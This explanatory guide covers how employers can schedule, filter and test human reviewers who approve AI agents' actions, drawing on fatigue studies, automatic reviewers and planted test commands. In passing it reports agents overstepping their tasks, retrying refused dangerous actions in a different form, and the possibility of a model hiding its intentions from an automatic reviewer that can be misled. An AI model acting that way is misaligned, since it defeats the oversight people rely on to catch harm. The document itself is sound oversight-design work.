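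The two positions overlap, because Mitchell and colleagues also favour automatic checks and want to save human attention for decisions that need it. On present evidence, moving routine approvals to a classifier is likely to prevent far more harm than giving approvers extra breaks. Approvers would then see fewer requests, and a larger share of those should be dangerous, which ought to make the approvers more alert. The people who review high-stakes changes will still need a schedule, but no one seems to have published a trial of breaks, rotation or shifts for them.

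Asking for approval less often is not a safe substitute for a good check. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that options such as "always allow" reduce fatigue by trusting the agent with more. As a result, more of the agent's actions go unexamined.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law to require human oversight, but its article on oversight contains nothing about breaks, workload or shift length. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current to 27 July 2026, covers only AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that people can understand, override and stop them. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical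 traits, two people must separately confirm a match.

These duties do not yet apply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for the other.

The *Human oversight guideline* (2025), non-binding compliance advice from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA), recommends training to counter over-reliance, along with a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately gives a wrong answer to test whether the overseer notices. An employer could learn from these planted test items how often overseers miss errors, but not whether a shorter session would help.

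A report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to a limit on workload. It recommends that each organisation set a maximum number of reviews per person in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. When requests exceed the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The report also suggests reserving for people some decisions that could be automated, so that reviewers stay engaged and keep their skills.

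Such a cap limits task load, which the airport studies suggest is more useful than limiting minutes alone. It is also easier to enforce than at an airport, because agents can wait for approval, while passengers have flights to catch. Reid and colleagues leave each organisation to set the number, which it would have to do by measuring how many planted errors its reviewers catch at different loads.

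## Setting and testing a schedule for approvers

There is no published trial to copy, so an employer has to build a schedule for approvers from evidence about other work and then test it. It makes sense to remove pointless requests from the queue before planning breaks, because an employer who plans around the full queue will schedule too many breaks.

A dedicated reviewer, who approves requests from other people's agents, can hand over to a colleague, but someone who approves their own agent's actions usually has nobody to take over. Most of a rota is therefore no use to them.

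### Counting requests and the time they need

For a week or more, the employer logs when each request appears, when someone answers it and what the answer is. The requests are counted per quarter of an hour, because a daily total hides the rushes. The log can't show how long a careful decision takes, because people click through some requests and leave others waiting while they are at lunch. To measure that, the employer can time several rested reviewers as they work out what each command in a sample of requests would do.

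Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives a simple check on whether the work fits the staff:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items to review, L is the reviewer time each one needs and C is the reviewer time available. Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 requests a day and a careful decision takes 45 seconds. Reviewing them all carefully takes 25 hours. Two people who each review for four hours have only eight hours between them, or about 14 seconds per request, and no pattern of breaks can make up the difference.

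Reviewers who are short of time may become more lenient. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. Leniency is the dangerous error for approvers too. But Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and L varies a great deal. Listing the files in a folder and running a script that rewrites a database each count as one request, so estimating L separately for each kind of request is better.

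Hiring more reviewers only postpones overload if requests keep multiplying. When the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff delays overload by ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Naito was thinking of patent offices, courts and journals, which can't control how much people submit, but an employer can limit requests by running fewer agents.

### Removing requests that need no human

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way of sorting requests. Rules block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person judges the rest. The sorting depends on whether an action can be undone and how much damage it could do. Rules can allow renaming a scratch file, which is trivial and reversible, but should block publishing a password, which nobody can take back. Installing software on a shared server is a reasonable thing to ask a person about.

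Rules that allow actions are often broader than they look. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule to allow shell commands. It reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad, such as allowing every command that starts with "python".

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes narrower controls. A "deny" rule blocks an action in every mode. An "ask" rule sends a tool's requests to the user even in the mode that skips other permission checks. An employer can use "ask" rules for the few actions that a person must always review.

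An automatic reviewer can decide most of the requests that the rules don't settle. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the one that OpenAI uses with its coding agent, Codex. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits what the agent can change. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. The reviewer, a separate AI agent, approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the refused cases and asked the user about the other three.

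Cutting the requests from 720 to three nearly removes the scheduling problem, but some of the risk remains. In tests with artificial cases, the automatic reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its task. About one in ten would therefore have gone ahead without a person seeing it, because people see only what the reviewer refuses. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and they warn that it does not protect against a model that hides its intentions.

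It would therefore be sensible to show people a random sample of the automatic approvals as well. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, propose something similar for submarine crews who watch for cyberattacks. Their system, which they have not yet tested, would hide minor alerts from a busy operator, keep them all for audit, and regularly make the operator review a sample.

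Suppose rules and an automatic reviewer settle 1,600 of the company's 2,000 requests. The other 400 take 300 minutes to review, so two reviewers would each have 200 requests, or two and a half hours of work.

### Why a shorter queue can catch more

Sending people fewer requests looks like a sacrifice of safety for convenience, since the filter will let some dangerous actions through. Emre Turan's simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026) shows how it can have the opposite effect. An AI model scores 125 agent actions for risk, and a guard sends those above a chosen score to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability depends on how many requests have already come:

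reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The chance of stopping one then falls to 60% by the 45th request and 20% by the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

When the guard sent this reviewer all 125 requests, 57% of the dangerous actions went ahead. At the best setting, it sent only the 80 requests (64%) it scored as riskiest, and 42% of the dangerous actions went ahead. Turan classed 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, so sending 45 fewer requests stopped about 12 more dangerous actions. The guard let some dangerous actions run without review, but removing the low-scoring requests moved the remaining dangerous ones earlier in the queue, when the reviewer was still reliable. With a capacity of 50, the best setting was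 to send 72%.

The fatigue curve is an assumption, and Turan says that the result follows from it. No human reviewer took part. One person labelled the actions, and the three raters, who agreed with a kappa of 0.52, were AI models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. The simulation is a good reason to test a shorter queue, but employers can't use it to decide how short the queue should be.

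*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates an expert who shares the job of classifying images with an AI model. The expert warms up before tiring. In one version, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% over the first twentieth of the workload and then declines towards 70%. A program learned which images to send to the expert, taking into account how many the expert had already judged. It was more accurate than earlier methods, which assume that people's accuracy stays constant. The curve is again assumed, and the expert recovers only between sessions, so the simulation can't show when to take a break.

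The closest evidence from real people is less encouraging. In Yan's experiment, the automatic reviewer approved eight of the 18 actions and sent people the other ten, which included all seven overreaching ones. Overreaching actions therefore made up 70% of these people's queue, compared with 39% for the group that judged every action. They also spent about 12 seconds on each request instead of eight. Yet they blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, compared with 59.6% in the other group.

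Eighteen requests in a couple of minutes are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't contradict the simulations. But it does give reason to doubt that people become more alert simply because a filter has removed the harmless requests. Any benefit from filtering should appear in long sessions.

### Capping a session by requests and by minutes

A session could end after 50 requests or 40 minutes, whichever comes first. The 50-request limit comes from how Anthropic grouped its results, and nobody has shown that detection drops at that point. Forty minutes is the longest session that looks safe when people control their own pace. When the queue sets the pace, 20 minutes is a better limit.

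On a quiet afternoon, a reviewer might see only 15 requests before the 40-minute limit ends the session. During a busy period, the same person might reach the 50-request limit in ten minutes, spending 12 seconds on each. A careful decision takes 45 seconds in this example, so the reviewer would get an early break for hasty work. The approval tool should therefore release requests no faster than people can read them, even if the agents have to wait.

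Conklin and colleagues warn that holding requests back can be risky, because the conditions that overload a submarine crew, such as a crowded passage, are also those in which a cyberattack would do the most harm. Similarly, agents send more requests during a software release, and mistakes do more harm. At busy times, the tool should therefore delay only low-risk requests.

Suppose a reviewer gets 200 requests, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them. The reviewer refuses 17% of the dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, as Anthropic's testers did early and late in a session. If a break restores half of that drop (a restored share of 0.5), the reviewer's refusal rate for dangerous actions after the break is 5% + 0.5 × (17% − 5%) = 11%.

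| Schedule | Requests 1–50 | 51–100 | 101–150 | 151–200 | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 17% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Break every 50, restored share 0.5 | 17% | 11% | 11% | 11% | 12.5% |
| Break every 50, restored share 1 | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |

Adding three ten-minute breaks to two and a half hours of reviewing is worth the time, because it could double the number of dangerous actions caught. But even perfectly rested reviewers would approve 83% of dangerous actions, because rest only returns people to their fresh level. The gain may also be smaller than the table suggests, since fatigue may not explain all of the difference between Anthropic's early and late figures.

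A filter could help as much as breaks do. If it sends the reviewer only the riskiest 50 of the 200 requests, the reviewer's catch rate stays at 17%. Filtering then beats one long session if those 50 contain more than 47% of the dangerous actions (8 ÷ 17), even if the other 150 run unchecked. To beat breaks with a restored share of 0.5, those 50 would have to contain more than 74%.

An employer could also try to raise the detection rate of fresh approvers. If clearer requests raised it from 17% to 34% and detection still fell to 5% after 50 requests, approvers would catch 12.25% of dangerous commands over one long session, about as many as with breaks that restore half of the lost detection. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools show more clearly what an action would do and whether anyone could reverse it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking approvers at high-stakes moments what assumption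 their approval rests on. Neither idea has a measured effect on refusals of dangerous commands, so an employer should test them along with the breaks.

### Rest or another duty

The two reviewers in the example can alternate sessions of 50 requests, which take 37.5 minutes at 45 seconds per request. While one reviews, the other rests for ten minutes with notifications off and does something else for the remaining 27.5 minutes. Each works four sessions, and together they clear the 400 requests in five hours.

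Those 27 minutes should go to something unlike reviewing, such as customer calls, or to a longer rest. One reviewer alone could also clear the queue in a little over six hours, with eight sessions and seven ten-minute breaks. But the agents would have to wait during every break, and nobody could step in if the reviewer fell ill.

### Handovers and the daily limit

Reviewers should hand over between an agent's tasks, even if that makes a session a few minutes shorter or longer. Handovers are probably easier here than in air traffic control, because the agent can stop while the two reviewers talk. The outgoing reviewer leaves a short note of what the user asked for, which of the agent's actions can't be undone, which requests are waiting, and which ones the reviewer refused and why.

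The note about refusals matters most because an agent often responds to a refusal by looking for another way to reach the same goal. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative more than half of the time. But the next attempt may be the same dangerous action in a different form, and a new reviewer who doesn't know about the first refusal could easily approve it. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the tool recorded that an approach was forbidden, the decision would still apply after a change of reviewer.

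No study of approvers gives a daily limit. Four hours of reviewing, spread over the shift, is a cautious starting point, because airport screeners who worked for four hours without a break detected fewer threats in the third and fourth hours. At 45 seconds per request, four hours is enough for 320. Both reviewers in the example are well within that limit, but one person handling all 400 would exceed it. The limit should cover every queue a person serves and be lower at night, when breaks seem to help less.

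Managers should not treat the limit as a quota. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, such as volume targets. They also advise against choosing reviewers who benefit when the agent's work goes ahead.

### People who approve their own agents

A colleague can't easily relieve a programmer who is approving an agent's requests, because the colleague would need time to learn what the agent is supposed to be doing. It may be more practical to change when the agent asks for permission. After 50 requests or 40 minutes, the tool could hold all requests for ten minutes while the programmer rests and the agent carries on with work that needs no permission. A request that nobody answers in time should count as refused.

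Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, provide some mathematical support for holding work back. They describe a person's recent load with a number x between 0 and 1, which changes at the rate:

dx/dt = (b − x) ÷ τ

b is 1 while the person works and 0 while they are idle, and τ sets how long past work continues to count. If τ is 30 minutes, half an hour of steady work raises x from 0 to 0.63, and a ten-minute pause lowers it to 0.45. In the model, people take longer over each task when x is very high. Savla and Frazzoli prove that it is then best to release a task only when x is below a threshold. This lets tasks arrive at the highest rate the person can handle without an ever-growing backlog.

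So a pause doesn't necessarily reduce how much work gets done, at least for someone who slows down when overloaded. Approvers may speed up instead. The proof is about time and doesn't cover how many mistakes people make.

Asking less often also helps. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people watched agents carry out multi-step tasks and repaired the agents' mistakes. Confirmation requests were timed using a model that compared the time a check takes with the time needed to find and correct an error and redo the later steps. With these checks, people finished 13.54% faster, and 81% preferred them to a single check at the end. This is a reason to group requests at natural stopping points. However, the reported gains are in time and preference, and a later check doesn't help if the agent has already done something irreversible.

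Holding requests during a break creates a backlog. If five agents each ask ten times an hour, about eight requests would be waiting after a ten-minute break, and the approver may be tempted to approve them all at once. The tool could instead show them one at a time, grouped by task, with the riskiest first.

A strict hold could also lead people to bypass approval altogether, since Trębacz and colleagues report that users frustrated by permission requests switch to a mode with no restrictions. It would be safer to let people override the hold while fixed rules continue to block the worst actions. The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study already oversee agents partly by setting limits in advance. An approver could do this at the start of the day, when fresh, by deciding what the agent must never do. These limits have to be definite, because an "ask" rule leaves the decision for later,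 as most of the standing rules in Yan's experiment did.

A second person can still review requests for the few changes that could do serious harm. Nobody seems to have tested whether holding ordinary requests until after a break makes approvers refuse more dangerous requests.

### Testing the schedule

An employer can plant dangerous commands in the queue, as Anthropic did, by changing only the text of a request. After the reviewer judges the planted command, the tool must show the real request, since nobody has judged it yet. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not when.

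Yan's experiment shows how important it is to choose commands that everyone agrees are dangerous. The study counted phoning the airport to confirm a flight as overreach, yet 88% of the people who judged every action let the agent do it. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

The requests to replace with planted commands are chosen at random before each session, so that reviewers can't learn when to expect them. Random placement also makes the comparison between early and late requests fair, because it doesn't depend on when an agent does its riskier work. In a session of 200 requests, a draw across the whole session would put only about a quarter of the planted commands in the first 50, so drawing equal numbers from the first 50 and the remaining 150 is more efficient.

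The number of planted items needed for each schedule is roughly:

items = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates. The factor 7.85 gives a two-sided test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of finding one that doesn't exist.

| Hit rates to tell apart | Planted items per schedule |
|---|---|
| 17% and 5% | 103 |
| 17% and 8% | 208 |
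| 12.5% and 8% | 709 |
| 17% and 12% | 774 |

If 2% of requests are planted, the two reviewers in the example see eight planted items a day between them. They could tell 17% from 5% in 26 working days but would need about 194 to tell 17% from 12%. A small team can therefore find out whether detection falls sharply late in a session, but it can't fine-tune the length of its breaks. Planting more items would speed up the test, but reviewers would come to expect dangerous commands more often than they occur in real work.

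Each reviewer should work under both schedules, with the schedule for each day picked at random. The share of planted items should be the same under both. The formula assumes that every answer is independent, which isn't quite true when two people give all the answers, and their results may not apply to anyone else. The employer should set the number of items in advance instead of stopping as soon as the results look good.

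The test also needs a false alarm rate, and the share of ordinary requests that reviewers refuse is a good enough estimate. Suppose a new schedule raises refusals of planted commands from 5% to 17%, while refusals of ordinary requests rise from 3% to 12%. Sensitivity (d′) is 0.24 before the change and 0.22 after it. The reviewers have become more willing to refuse any request, but no better at recognising danger. The change might still be worthwhile, but it would quadruple needless refusals.

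### Signs of failure

A schedule that works in a trial can become less effective later. Planted items accumulate too slowly to give early warning, but the ordinary log can show problems sooner.

| Sign | What the log shows | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Faster approvals | Less time per request, or no more time for a long script than for a short command | Practice, or simpler requests |
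| Fewer refusals | A smaller share of requests refused, month by month | Better agents or better rules |
| Skipped breaks | Sessions beyond 50 requests or 40 minutes, or answers sent during a break | A single emergency |
| Hurried handovers | Shorter notes, and approvals within seconds of taking over | Nothing to pass on |

Mitchell and colleagues suggest the comparison between review time and complexity in the first row. They also suggest checking whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise, because reviewers who no longer ask questions have probably stopped reviewing.

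Small changes in these figures are often due to chance. With 400 requests a day, a fall in refusals from 3% to 2% means eight refusals instead of 12, which could easily happen on any one day. An 80% chance of confirming such a fall requires about 3,800 requests before the change and 3,800 after it, or nearly ten working days of each. The planted commands can then help to explain the fall. If reviewers approve faster but still catch as many planted commands as before, practice is the likely reason.

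Skipped breaks and hurried handovers usually mean the queue is too long. Before blaming anyone, the employer should recalculate V × L, and then remove more requests, slow the agents down or add a reviewer.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that these measures become less reliable once people know their jobs depend on them. A reviewer judged on time per request can leave each one open for 45 seconds without reading it, and a reviewer judged on refusals can refuse a few harmless requests every hour. Results on planted commands are harder to fake, but colleagues may describe the commands to each other, so the employer needs a steady supply of new ones. It is safer to use the team's pooled results to adjust the queue and the breaks rather than to appraise individuals.
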